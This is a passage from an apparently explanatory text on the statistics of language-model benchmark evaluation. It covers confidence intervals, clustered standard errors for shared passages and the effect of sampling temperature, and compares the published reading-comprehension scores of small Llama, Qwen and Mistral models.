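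With 100 questions, the simple 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap's coverage was also too low. The Wilson interval and the Beta posterior came close to the intended coverage even in very small tests, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend using one of these two. They agree that the simple method works well with thousands of questions, but they don't give a number at which it becomes safe because that depends on the case. They argue that the two methods they recommend are just as easy to use and no worse in large samples.

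Brown and colleagues had already shown why no number of questions is safe for the simple interval. When the true proportion is 0.2, the interval's coverage is 94.6% with 30 observations but only 92.8% with 98. The figures are the same for 0.8, because the interval works the same way whether we count right or wrong answers. Coverage jumps because the number of right answers is always a whole number. A tiny change in the true proportion or in the number of questions can mean that the interval for one possible score no longer contains the true proportion, and coverage then falls by the whole probability of that score. With 100 observations, coverage drops from 95.2% to 91.1% when the true proportion moves from 0.106 to 0.107.

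Binomial probabilities give the coverage of each interval for 300 independent questions, a sample size Bowyer and colleagues didn't simulate. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, the simple interval covers it about 94.7% of the time and the Wilson interval about 94.9%. The ends of A's five intervals differ by at most half a point. At this accuracy, the choice of interval hardly matters, and its effect is trivial compared with those of prompts and answer extraction.

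The choice of interval matters more for very accurate models and for small subgroups of questions. If the true accuracy is 95%, the simple interval from 300 questions covers it about 92% of the time, against about 95% for the Wilson interval. For a subgroup, suppose 30 of the 300 questions need arithmetic and model A gets 24 of them right. The simple interval for its accuracy on arithmetic questions is then 65.7% to 94.3%, and the Wilson interval is 62.7% to 90.5%. Since the Wilson interval takes one line of code, testers may as well use it every time.

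### Questions that share a passage

All five methods, as described so far, assume that A's marks on different questions are independent. In reading comprehension this is often false, because misreading one passage can lead A to answer several questions wrong. Five questions on one passage therefore give less information than five questions on five passages.

Clustered standard errors, which come from the social sciences, allow for this. A cluster here is the group of questions about one passage. In Miller's formula, s with the subscripts i and c is the mark on question i about passage c, s̄ is the overall score, and SE is the ordinary standard error:

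SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) )

The triple sum covers every ordered pair of different questions within each passage. For each pair, the program multiplies the two marks' differences from the overall score. With a score of 0.8, a pair of right answers contributes 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, a pair of wrong answers contributes (−0.8) × (−0.8) = 0.64, and a mixed pair contributes 0.2 × (−0.8) = −0.16. If the marks within a passage are unrelated, 64% of pairs will be right on both questions, 4% wrong on both and 32% mixed, so the average contribution is 0.64 × 0.04 + 0.04 × 0.64 − 0.32 × 0.16 = 0. If A tends to get whole passages right or wrong, there are more matching pairs, the sum is positive and the standard error grows.

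Suppose that A's 300 invented questions came from 60 passages with five questions each, and that marks within a passage have a correlation of 0.2. (A correlation of 0 means the marks are unrelated, and 1 means that A gets either all or none of a passage's questions right.) At 80% accuracy, A then answers a question correctly 84% of the time if it got another question on the same passage right, but only 64% of the time if it got that one wrong. Each passage has 5 × 4 = 20 ordered pairs of questions, which makes 1,200 pairs in all. Each pair contributes on average the correlation times the variance of a mark, 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.032, for a total of 38.4. Dividing by 300² gives 0.00043. Adding the square of the ordinary standard error, 0.00053, gives 0.00096, and the square root is 0.031. The correlation therefore raises the standard error from 2.3 to 3.1 percentage points and widens the 95% interval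 to roughly 74% to 86%.

When all passages have the same number of questions m and the within-passage correlation is ρ, the calculation reduces to a single factor:

SE(clustered) = SE × √(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With five questions per passage and a correlation of 0.2 between results on questions about the same passage, the variance of the score is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times what it would be if the questions were independent. The 300 questions therefore measure accuracy as precisely as 300/1.8, or about 167, independent ones. With a correlation of 1, they would be equivalent to only 60, the number of passages.

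Miller measured both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on full benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions | Passages | Ordinary error (points) | Clustered error (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H, but its score is much less certain once the calculation allows for shared passages. This is partly because DROP has about 16 questions per passage and RACE-H has between three and four. DROP also has a higher within-passage correlation, about 0.5 compared with 0.1 for RACE-H, if we treat the passages as equal in size and solve the formula for ρ. With RACE-H's correlation, DROP's ratio would be only about 1.5. Many DROP questions on the same passage require similar operations, such as counting the touchdowns in a football report, which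 may be why a model often gets them right or wrong together. RACE's exam questions tend to test different things about a text.

By this measure, DROP's 9,622 questions give about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones, and RACE-H's 3,498 give about as much as 2,900. Miller concludes that the confidence intervals for reading-comprehension benchmarks in Meta's Llama 3 report are probably too narrow.

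### One question per passage or whole passages

A tester who wants 300 questions and has plenty of passages should take one question from each of 300 passages. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is then 2.3 points, compared with 3.1 in the invented example, which uses every question from 60 passages. The usual prompt repeats the passage for each question, so this takes no more computation. RACE-H, DROP and Belebele all have enough passages.

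If the tester picks passages at random and then one question from each, a question from a passage with two questions is more likely to be chosen than one from a passage with 20. The score then estimates the average over passages, which may differ from the average over questions. Choosing passages with probability proportional to their number of questions removes most of the difference.

If the law firm has only 60 contracts, asking one question about each gives a standard error of 5.2 points. Asking five about each reduces it to 3.1 points if the correlation between answers about the same contract is 0.2. Extra questions on the same passage therefore reduce the standard error, but by less than the same number of questions on new passages would.

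The worst way to choose 300 questions is to take the first 300 in a file that lists them by passage. In DROP, these would come from about 18 passages. If the within-passage correlation were 0.5, the standard error at 80% accuracy would be about 7 points, the same as for about 34 independent questions. Shuffling the file first avoids most of this added error. A random sample of 300 DROP questions will rarely include more than two or three from the same passage, so the clustered standard error is only about a tenth larger than the ordinary one.

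If a tester only wants to estimate a model's accuracy on the benchmark itself, shuffling the questions before sampling removes the need to adjust for shared passages. When every question has the same chance of selection, independently of its passage, the ordinary standard error with the finite-population correction is correct. The tester needs the clustered standard error if they sampled whole passages or want to generalize to new ones.

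### When there are too few passages

Clustered standard errors are reliable only when a test has many passages. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests in which each passage had its own accuracy, which varied around the model's overall accuracy. In small tests, the ordinary intervals had too little coverage, as expected, but so did the clustered ones.

If all 300 questions are about a single passage, Miller's formula gives a clustered standard error of exactly zero, because the distances of the marks from their own average add up to zero. The formula estimates how much passages differ by comparing the passages in the sample, so it needs more than one. With five or ten passages, the estimate is still erratic. It is also too small on average, because the formula measures distances from the sample's own score, which is always closer to the sample's marks than the true accuracy is.

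Two common corrections are to multiply the squared standard error by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of passages, and to replace 1.96 with the larger value from Student's t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. That value is 2.26 for ten passages and 2.00 for 60, so the invented example, with 60 passages, needs almost no correction. These corrections work less well when a few passages have most of the questions. Economists often have the same problem with data from a few regions, and *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) draws on a large literature about it, which covers methods such as a resampling procedure called the wild cluster bootstrap.

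Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian model of the passages. Their program draws 10,000 random pairs of values, each an overall accuracy and a measure of how alike the passages are. It weights each pair by how well it predicts the number of right answers on each passage, then calculates the interval from the weighted accuracies. Of the methods they tried, only this one had the right coverage at every sample size. However, the simulated data came from the same model the method assumes, an advantage it wouldn't have on real passages. The program is about a dozen lines long and runs in a fraction of a second. For a test with 10 or 20 passages, this method seems a better choice than the clustered formula.

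### Randomness in the answers

So far the only source of chance has been the choice of questions. If the program draws tokens at random, the answers themselves add another. Miller writes the mark on a question as the sum of two parts. One is the average mark that the model would get if it answered this question again and again. The other is the random departure from that average on a particular occasion. The variance of the score splits in the same way:

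variance of the score = (variance between questions + average variance within a question)/n

When a model answers each question once, the ordinary standard error already includes both the variation from the choice of questions and the randomness in the model's answers. The variances from these two sources always add up to p(1 − p), where p is the model's expected accuracy, so a tester doesn't need to add a separate term for random answers.

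Two hypothetical models, both with an accuracy of 80%, show how differently the variance can divide. The first always answers the same 80% of questions correctly and always gets the other 20% wrong, so all of its variance of 0.16 lies between questions. The second has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, so all of its variance lies within questions. With one answer to each of 300 questions, both have a standard error of 2.3 points. Averaging many answers to each question would leave the first model's standard error at 2.3 points but reduce the second's towards zero.

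Real models fall between these extremes. According to NIST's summary, a group of models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks. On one, word problems about a table of penguins, the models were fairly consistent on any given question, but some questions were much harder than others. On the other, which asks whether an argument is logically valid, the questions differed less in difficulty and the models were less consistent.

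Averaging a model's marks over K answers to each question divides the variance within questions by K but leaves the variance between questions unchanged. Suppose model A always answers half of the questions correctly and has a 60% chance on each of the rest. Its accuracy is 80%, the variance between questions is 0.04 and the average variance within them is 0.12. On 300 questions, one answer per question gives a standard error of √(0.16/300), or 2.3 points. Four answers per question reduce it to √((0.04 + 0.03)/300), or 1.5 points, and further repeats cannot reduce it below about 1.2 points.

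Miller works out a case in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Sampling two answers per question instead of one then reduces the variance of the score by a third, four answers by half, and six by five ninths. No number of answers per question can reduce it by more than two thirds.

Treating four answers to each of 300 questions as 1,200 independent results understates the standard error. In the example above, it would give 1.2 points instead of 1.5. If 1,200 different questions are available, asking each of them once is a better use of 1,200 replies, and the standard error is then 1.2 points. Repeated answers are worth collecting when the tester has run out of questions.

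It is also a mistake to run the same 300 questions five times and report the spread of the five scores as the uncertainty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) explains that this spread reflects only the randomness of the answers and ignores the choice of questions. The spread is also a poor measure of that randomness. In Wang's simulation of 100 questions answered five times by coin flip, an estimate of the variance from the five overall scores was about 500 times as variable as one from the marks on each question.

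*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) offers a Bayesian interval for accuracy when a model answers each question repeatedly. The method starts with a uniform prior for every question, updates it with the answers to that question, and combines the results. The paper tests it on four mathematics competitions, with up to 80 answers per problem. The method treats the set of questions as fixed, so it estimates accuracy on the benchmark and accounts only for randomness in the answers. It also needs many answers per question, because the uniform prior has the same effect as adding one right and one wrong answer to each. With a single answer per question, it would estimate A's accuracy at 60% instead of 80%.

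### Next-token scoring and temperature

On multiple-choice questions, a tester can remove the randomness of the answers without repeating any questions by using the probability of the correct letter as the mark, as Miller suggests. In the earlier example, where the letter probabilities are 0.11, 0.83, 0.04 and 0.02 and B is correct, the mark would be 0.83. This is the average mark the model would get over endless random draws, so the variance within questions disappears. The tester then calculates the standard error from the standard deviation of these fractional marks.

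Miller's method works only if the model answers without reasoning first and assigns nearly all of the probability to the valid letters. It also measures something different from the usual score, which gives full marks for a question whenever the correct letter is the most probable. A model that assigns the correct letter a probability of 0.6 on every question would score 60% by this method and 100% by the usual one.

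Lowering the temperature also makes answers steadier. The temperature is the number by which the program divides the token scores before applying the softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the probability of B among the same four letters would be 0.98, and at 0 the program always takes the most probable token. Repeated runs then give nearly identical results, which looks like an improvement in precision.

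Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. Suppose the model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At a temperature of 1, the variance between questions is 1/12 and the average variance within them is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At a temperature of 0, the model always gets a question right if that chance was above one half and always gets it wrong if it was below. The variance within questions falls to 0, but the variance between them triples to 1/4. The score from a single run is therefore as uncertain as before, and averaging repeated answers can no longer reduce that uncertainty.

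Lowering the temperature to 0 can also change the accuracy. If the model's chances of answering each question correctly at a temperature of 1 are spread evenly from one third to 1, it gets two thirds of the questions right at that temperature and three quarters at 0. The variance between questions rises about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16.

Wang found the same shift in real data. On CRUXEval, a test of code comprehension, most of the variance in differences between models was within questions at a temperature of 0.8 but between questions at 0.2, while the total stayed the same. Across Wang's benchmarks, the variance within questions was usually larger than the variance between them at temperatures from 0.7 to 1. Those results come largely from code and mathematics, where a model writes a long answer and has many chances to make a mistake. One-letter answers about a short passage probably vary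 less, so repeating each question would reduce sampling error less.

Miller makes an exception for testers who want to know how the model performs at the lower temperature. Someone who will always have model A choose the most probable token should test it that way. The standard error is still √(p(1 − p)/n), and the only way to reduce it is to add questions.

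## Accuracy measured in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models

Most small instruction-tuned models released in 2024 and 2025 correctly answer about 80% to 93% of ordinary English reading-comprehension questions, provided the scoring program can parse their answers. Accuracy varied much more among slightly older models.

### CosmosQA scores from 2024

Ye and colleagues tested eleven open models of 6 to 14 billion parameters on their 10,000 six-option CosmosQA questions. They used half of the questions to set up a measure of uncertainty and computed accuracy on the other 5,000. Every prompt included five worked examples, and the most probable letter counted as the answer. Because early trials showed that wording mattered, each score is an average over three prompts. The first added no instruction to the question and its options, the second added a general instruction about multiple-choice questions,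 and the third added one written for the task.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B | 91.5 | 90.7 to 92.3 |
| Yi 6B | 86.0 | 85.0 to 86.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 85.3 | 84.3 to 86.2 |
| Qwen 7B | 83.9 | 82.8 to 84.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 81.9 | 80.8 to 83.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 77.2 | 76.0 to 78.4 |
| InternLM 7B | 73.9 | 72.6 to 75.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 65.8 | 64.5 to 67.1 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 65.4 | 64.1 to 66.7 |
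| MPT 7B | 31.7 | 30.4 to 33.0 |
| Falcon 7B | 25.0 | 23.8 to 26.2 |

The intervals here and below are Wilson intervals calculated from the number of questions. They are slightly too narrow because some CosmosQA questions share a story. The two extra options were never correct, so a model guessing among the other four would score 25%, and Falcon 7B did no better than that.

These seem to be base models, since the study tested several chat versions separately. Averaged over the study's five tasks, the chat versions of Llama 2 were less accurate than the base models when the prompt used their chat template. With the base models' plain prompt, the 7B and 13B chat versions were more accurate.

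Newer models have replaced all the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma models in this table. Llama 3.1 8B replaced the two Llama 2 models, Ministral 3 replaced Mistral 7B, and Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 replaced Gemma 7B. Qwen has since released Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. Most of the reading-comprehension results below are for intermediate generations, and none are for Llama 3.2, Qwen3.5 or Ministral 3.

*The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) tested Ministral 3 on 137 questions about the foundations of early literacy, none of which came with a passage. The 8B model got 58 right and the 3B model 57, or about 42% each, with intervals of roughly 34% to 51%. Llama 3.2 3B scored 33%. These low scores are weak evidence of how well the models would answer questions about a passage.

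### RACE, Belebele and a school reading test

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the largest set of comparable results in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*. They ran 16 models on 24 benchmarks. The benchmarks included all 4,934 RACE test questions, with three worked examples in each prompt. They tested every model twice, once with a direct prompt and once with an added instruction to reason step by step. EvalScope, a program for running benchmarks, marked the answers.

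*Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) includes Belebele scores for Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B in six languages. *Bielik 11B v3* (2026), a report on a model built in Poland, averages Belebele scores over 28 European language variants.

In *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) used a much smaller set of 240 multiple-choice reading questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests American pupils in grades 4, 8 and 12. The prompt had no worked examples and asked the model to read the passage and answer as well as it could. The models answered in free text at a temperature of 0, and a follow-up prompt extracted the chosen option.

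In the table, an asterisk marks an interval that is too narrow because questions share passages.

| Test and number of questions | Model | Accuracy, % (95% interval) | With step-by-step instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE, 4,934 | Llama 3 8B | 49.6 (48.2 to 51.0)* | 65.1 (63.7 to 66.4)* |
| RACE, 4,934 | Llama 3.1 8B | 72.3 (71.0 to 73.5)* | 82.4 (81.3 to 83.4)* |
| RACE, 4,934 | Qwen2.5 3B | 81.2 (80.1 to 82.3)* | 81.3 (80.1 to 82.3)* |
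| RACE, 4,934 | Qwen2.5 7B | 87.6 (86.7 to 88.5)* | 86.2 (85.2 to 87.1)* |
| RACE, 4,934 | Qwen2.5 14B | 91.1 (90.2 to 91.8)* | 90.7 (89.9 to 91.5)* |
| RACE, 4,934 | Qwen3 8B, thinking off | 88.5 (87.6 to 89.4)* | 90.4 (89.6 to 91.2)* |
| RACE, 4,934 | Qwen3 8B, thinking on | 89.3 (88.4 to 90.2)* | 90.4 (89.6 to 91.2)* |
| Belebele, English, 900 | Mistral 7B | 79.4 (76.7 to 82.0)* | |
| Belebele, English, 900 | Qwen3 8B | 92.6 (90.7 to 94.1)* | |
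| Belebele, 28 variants, 900 each | Qwen2.5 14B | 85.9 (83.5 to 88.0) | |
| Belebele, 28 variants, 900 each | Qwen2.5 7B | 74.6 (71.7 to 77.3) | |
| Belebele, 28 variants, 900 each | Mistral Nemo 12B | 74.1 (71.2 to 76.9) | |
| NAEP, 240 | Llama 3.1 8B | 92.1 (88.0 to 94.9)* | |
| NAEP, 240 | Qwen2.5 7B | 90.0 (85.6 to 93.2)* | |
| NAEP, 240 | Mistral 7B | 86.7 (81.8 to 90.4)* | |

The correction is small for RACE. Miller's ratio for RACE-H would widen Llama 3.1 8B's interval from about ±1.2 points to about ±1.4. Belebele has at most two questions per passage, so even a within-passage correlation of 0.5 would widen its intervals by only a fifth. NAEP passages usually have several questions. With five per passage and a correlation of 0.2, the NAEP intervals would be a third wider.

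The averages over 28 language variants rest on 25,200 answers, but the questions are translations of the same 900. If we treated all the answers as independent, the interval for Qwen2.5 14B would be only 0.4 points on either side. The table's intervals instead use a sample size of 900, as if a model always got every translation of a question right or every one wrong, so they are probably too wide.

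Some rows may not show instruction-tuned models. *Bielik 11B v3* lists "Qwen2.5-7B" next to "Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct", so the 7B model may be a base model. The NAEP study names its three models without a label such as "Instruct".

None of these studies used BoolQ, SQuAD or DROP. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, used BoolQ with Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, but they trained the models further on each task, so their results don't measure how accurate the models are as downloaded.

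### 240 questions compared with 4,934

Llama 3.1 8B did better than Qwen2.5 7B on the NAEP test but worse on RACE. On NAEP, Llama answered 221 questions correctly and Qwen 216. On RACE, Qwen led by 15.3 points with the direct prompt and by 3.8 with the step-by-step instruction. The step-by-step result is the fairer comparison with NAEP, because the models also replied freely there.

The two results don't contradict each other. Llama's NAEP lead is five questions, and the intervals for the two models overlap almost completely. The pupils' grades divide the 240 questions into even smaller tests:

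| NAEP questions | Llama 3.1 8B right | Qwen2.5 7B right | Mistral 7B right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 4 (101) | 97 | 94 | 90 |
| Grade 8 (72) | 67 | 68 | 62 |
| Grade 12 (67) | 57 | 54 | 56 |

Qwen scored highest on the grade 8 questions, but Mistral scored higher than Qwen on the grade 12 questions. Llama and Qwen may really differ in which kinds of question they answer best, since NAEP and RACE come from different countries and have different purposes. A test of 240 questions is too small to distinguish that explanation from luck.

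With step-by-step reasoning, Llama also scored about 10 points higher on NAEP than on RACE, and Qwen scored about 4 points higher. Llama's two intervals are well apart, so chance is unlikely to explain its difference. A model's score of 92% on one reading test therefore poorly predicts its score on another.

### The same model in different reports

Llama 3.1 8B has at least four published scores on RACE. Wang and colleagues report 72.3% and 82.4%. Cappelletti and colleagues had earlier reported 78.1% when taking the most probable letter as the answer and 83.2% with prefilling. The lowest and highest scores are 11 points apart, which is too much for sampling error to explain, since the interval is little more than a point on either side. If both groups ran the complete test set, the whole gap comes from differences in procedure.

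Accuracy measurements for Gemma 2 9B differ far more. Cappelletti and colleagues measured 49.5% by taking the most probable letter as the model's answer, while Wang and colleagues measured 87.4% with their direct prompt.

The reports agree much better when the model gets help stating its answer. Gemma 2 9B scored 86.3% with prefilling and 86.6% with the step-by-step instruction. Llama 3.1 8B scored 83.2% with prefilling and 82.4% with the instruction. The two scores in each pair came from different prompts and software, so their agreement is decent evidence that the true figures are near 86% and 83%, and that the much lower scores mostly reflect unreadable answers.

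Llama 3 8B's 49.6% is similarly suspect. It is 23 points below Llama 3.1 8B's score with the same prompt, yet the two models score within 0.2 points of each other on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and within 2 points on LogiQA, a harder reading test. A model that had trouble reading would be unlikely to score so close to Llama 3.1 8B on both. Adding the step-by-step instruction raised Llama 3 8B's RACE score by 15.5 points, which also suggests a problem with the form of its answers. This remains a guess, because no one seems to have checked its replies by hand.

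### Larger models and newer models

Larger models in the same family nearly always score higher, and this is the best-supported pattern in the results. With the direct prompt, Qwen2.5 got 18.8% of RACE questions wrong at 3 billion parameters, 12.4% at 7 billion and 8.9% at 14 billion. Each increase in size removed roughly 30% of the errors, and the three intervals don't overlap. In the older CosmosQA results, scores also rose with size, by 7.6 points for Qwen between 7 and 14 billion parameters and by 11.4 points for Llama 2 between 7 and 13 billion.

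*Can LLMs Estimate Cognitive Complexity of Reading Comprehension Items?* (2025) also compared smaller and larger models from the same family. With one worked example and step-by-step reasoning, Mistral's score on reading questions rose from 59.8 at 7 billion parameters to 74.2 at 24 billion. Qwen2.5's rose from 74.8 at 7 billion to 82.8 at 32 billion.

Comparing generations is harder because developers usually change several things at once. The clearest gain is between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. On the NAEP questions, Llama 2 13B got 196 right, or 81.7%, with an interval of 76.3% to 86.1%. Llama 3.1 8B got 92.1% with fewer parameters, and the two intervals don't overlap. The apparent jump from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 on RACE is much weaker evidence of a gain because of the doubts about Llama 3's score.

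The newer Qwen generation was only slightly more accurate on RACE. Qwen3 has a thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before it answers. With this mode off, Qwen3 8B beat Qwen2.5 7B, which has slightly fewer parameters, by 0.9 points with the direct prompt and by 4.3 with the step-by-step instruction. Turning thinking on hardly changed Qwen3's accuracy on RACE.

### Qwen, Llama and Mistral at similar sizes

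Qwen2.5 7B beat Llama 3.1 8B on RACE with both prompts, despite being slightly smaller. Cappelletti and colleagues found that the older Qwen2 7B also beat that Llama model, by 3.5 points with prefilling. The only exception is the NAEP result, which rests on five questions. Qwen's lead on RACE is well supported, but 3 or 4 points is more believable than the 15 measured with the direct prompt.

Mistral 7B usually scores lowest among models of about its size. It came last of the three on NAEP, scored 13 points below Qwen3 8B on English Belebele, and scored 15 points below Qwen2.5 7B in *Can LLMs Estimate Cognitive Complexity of Reading Comprehension Items?* This is partly because the original Mistral 7B is a year older than Qwen2.5. In tests by Cappelletti and colleagues, the newer Ministral 8B scored between Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B on RACE. On European languages, Mistral Nemo 12B only matched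 Qwen2.5 7B, although a fairer comparison would use the instruction-tuned Qwen model.

These results compare particular models more than families. They leave open whether Ministral 3 still trails Qwen3.5 of the same size.

### Questions that need more reasoning

A model that does well on RACE can get most questions wrong on LogiQA, a reading test with 651 questions from civil service exams. Each question asks what follows logically from a short text. Each normally has its own text, so shared passages are not a concern. Wang and colleagues gave the questions without worked examples.

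| Model | LogiQA accuracy, % (95% interval) | With step-by-step instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 43.6 (39.9 to 47.5) | 41.5 (37.7 to 45.3) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.9 (38.2 to 45.8) | 42.1 (38.4 to 45.9) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 43.5 (39.7 to 47.3) | 46.2 (42.4 to 50.1) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.8 (49.9 to 57.6) | 54.2 (50.4 to 58.0) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 61.6 (57.8 to 65.3) | 58.2 (54.4 to 61.9) |
| Qwen3 8B, thinking off | 51.3 (47.5 to 55.1) | 42.7 (39.0 to 46.5) |
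| Qwen3 8B, thinking on | 75.6 (72.1 to 78.7) | 53.0 (49.2 to 56.8) |

Every model scored well below its best RACE result, usually by 30 to 40 points. Model size mattered more than it did on RACE, with a gap of 18 points between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models.

With the direct prompt, thinking raised Qwen3 8B's score by 24 points, but by less than one point on RACE. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) shows a similar effect on MLogiQA, a multilingual logic test, where thinking raised the 8B model's score from 51.4 to 69.0 and the 4B model's from 49.9 to 65.9. Without thinking, both were close to Qwen2.5 14B, which scored 51.3. On questions like these, much of the progress from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 seems to come from the thinking mode.

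The last column shows that telling Qwen3 8B to reason step by step when its thinking mode was already on lowered its LogiQA score by 22.6 points. The instruction seems unlikely to have made the model that much worse at logic. Perhaps many replies grew too long or ended without a recognisable answer letter, but the scores alone can't show whether this happened.

School questions show a milder version of the same pattern. NAEP's questions move from direct facts in grade 4 to interpretation in grade 12, and the passages get longer. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 96.0% to 85.1% between these grades, Qwen2.5 7B from 93.1% to 80.6%, and Mistral 7B from 89.1% to 83.6%. The size of the fall is uncertain because each model has only 67 answers at grade 12, but all eleven models in the study scored lower at grade 12 than at grade 4.

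### Scores in other languages

The next table combines the Belebele scores in *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* with that paper's figures for each language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. All the intervals are slightly too narrow because some questions share a passage.

| Language | Share of Common Crawl (%) | Mistral 7B, % (95% interval) | Qwen3 8B, % (95% interval) |
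|---|---|---|---|
| English | 43.37 | 79.4 (76.7 to 82.0)* | 92.6 (90.7 to 94.1)* |
| French | 4.52 | 67.1 (64.0 to 70.1)* | 90.9 (88.8 to 92.6)* |
| Spanish | 4.64 | 63.6 (60.4 to 66.6)* | 89.6 (87.4 to 91.4)* |
| Arabic | 0.66 | 51.2 (48.0 to 54.5)* | 87.0 (84.6 to 89.0)* |
| Hindi | 0.20 | 41.0 (37.8 to 44.2)* | 69.1 (66.0 to 72.0)* |
| Yoruba | 0.0009 | 29.3 (26.5 to 32.4)* | 29.7 (26.8 to 32.7)* |

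Both models score highest in English and barely beat the 25% expected from random guessing in Yoruba. In languages between these extremes, the gap between the models is much larger than in English. Qwen3 leads by 13 points in English and 36 in Arabic, so an English test would badly understate the difference for someone who needs Arabic.

*MultiWikiQA* (2025), a reading-comprehension benchmark in more than 300 languages, shows the same pattern. The instruction-tuned Llama model scored 74.5% in Afrikaans and 20.6% in Amharic, and the instruction-tuned Mistral model scored 76.5% and 22.1%.

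Training on more languages can matter more than extra parameters. Bielik 11B v3 averaged 83.0% over the 28 European variants of Belebele, compared with 68.7% for the previous version, v2.6, and 74.1% for the slightly larger Mistral Nemo. For v3, the developers expanded the training text fivefold and included 32 languages, but they also changed other parts of the training, so the languages may not account for the whole gain. The effect of language on accuracy is still very well supported, since it appears in several models and is much larger than the intervals.

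### Where scores crowd together

On the easier English tests, the better small models have little room left to improve. Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen3 8B both score 90% to 91% on RACE, while the larger Qwen3 30B, which uses about 3 billion of its parameters per token, scores 91.4%. On English Belebele, Qwen3 8B scores 92.6%, compared with 93.3% for Gemma 2 9B and 89.9% for the 32-billion-parameter Aya Expanse.

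Scores are most obviously crowded together on NAEP. Llama 3.1 8B got 221 of the 240 questions right, while Llama 3.1 70B and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini both got 222. Their scores differ much more on the study's mathematics questions, where they got 63%, 80% and 78% respectively at grade 12. LogiQA, or Belebele in a language such as Hindi, would distinguish good small models better than another few hundred easy English questions.

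## What a correct answer shows about reading

Llama 3.1 8B answered 221 of 240 NAEP questions correctly. This seems to be good evidence that it understands short English passages, though it would be weaker evidence if the model could have chosen many of those answers without the passage or had seen the questions in training. Errors in the answer key may also have caused some answers to be marked incorrectly. Adding more questions from the same source doesn't help, since 3,000 contain about the same share of faulty ones as 300.

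### Questions that need no passage

Someone who hasn't read the passage about the ferry can still guess why Ines kept looking at her watch. People do this when they are afraid of being late, and only option B mentions an event she could miss. But they would need the passage to know how many passengers were on board when the fog lifted.

A tester can run the test again with the passages hidden to find out how much of a score comes from questions the model can guess. The tester can also swap in a passage from a different question, which keeps the prompt's usual length and layout. Both controls can underestimate how well the model does without a passage. When the passage is hidden, an instruction-tuned model may reply that it is missing, which counts as a wrong answer, so letter probabilities or constrained output are safer than free replies. A swapped passage may happen to support a wrong option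 and lead the model to choose it.

Early results varied greatly between datasets. For *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) trained the systems of the time on data in which either the questions or the passages were useless. For SQuAD, they replaced each passage with random words and scattered the possible answers among them, because the answers have to come from the passage. F1 fell from 79.1 to 4.0. On the Children's Book Test, where systems supply a word missing from the sentence after a 20-sentence extract, one system found 54.0% of missing common nouns without the extract and 70.7% with it. Another did slightly better on missing verbs without the extract.

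Multiple-choice questions are easier to guess because the options give clues. In *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, Liusie, Raina and Gales (2022) trained an older kind of language model once with passages and once without. This kind of model scores the options instead of writing text. They used CosmosQA, an extended version of RACE, and ReClor, a set of hard logical reading questions. Random guessing would give 25% on each.

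| Dataset | Accuracy with passage (%) | Accuracy without passage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RACE++ | 85.0 | 57.3 |
| CosmosQA | 84.5 | 68.5 |
| ReClor | 69.8 | 51.8 |

After training on RACE++ without passages, the model still got 54.0% on CosmosQA without passages. This suggests that much of its skill carried over between datasets and did not depend on quirks that one dataset might have, such as longer right options. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2023) found in *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests* that systems also beat guessing on listening tests with little or none of the transcript.

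Liusie and colleagues also looked for the guessable questions one by one. They converted the model's option probabilities p into an effective number of options:

N = 2^H, where H = −Σ p log₂ p

N is 4 if all four options are equally probable, and about 1.8 if their probabilities are 0.11, 0.83, 0.04 and 0.02. A low N without the passage means that the model still gives most of the probability to one option. Three graduate students who also answered without the passages got 92% right on the 100 questions with the lowest N and 32% on the 100 with the highest, so people can use the same clues.

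Results for recent language models are patchier. *MGAL* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long documents in several languages, reports that 12 models averaged 0.73 with the document and 0.31 without it. Without the document, the models could still answer many questions about common sense or general policy, but they did much worse when the answer was a detail of the document.

Recent models also store far more facts than the systems of 2018 did. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) reports a closed-book accuracy (accuracy with no passage) of 34.1% for an ordinary model, averaged over SQuAD and the LAMA set of factual prompts. A model whose training text had been anonymised throughout scored 2.9%. The average doesn't show accuracy on SQuAD alone, but models can probably now score above the old F1 of 4.0 on SQuAD from memory.

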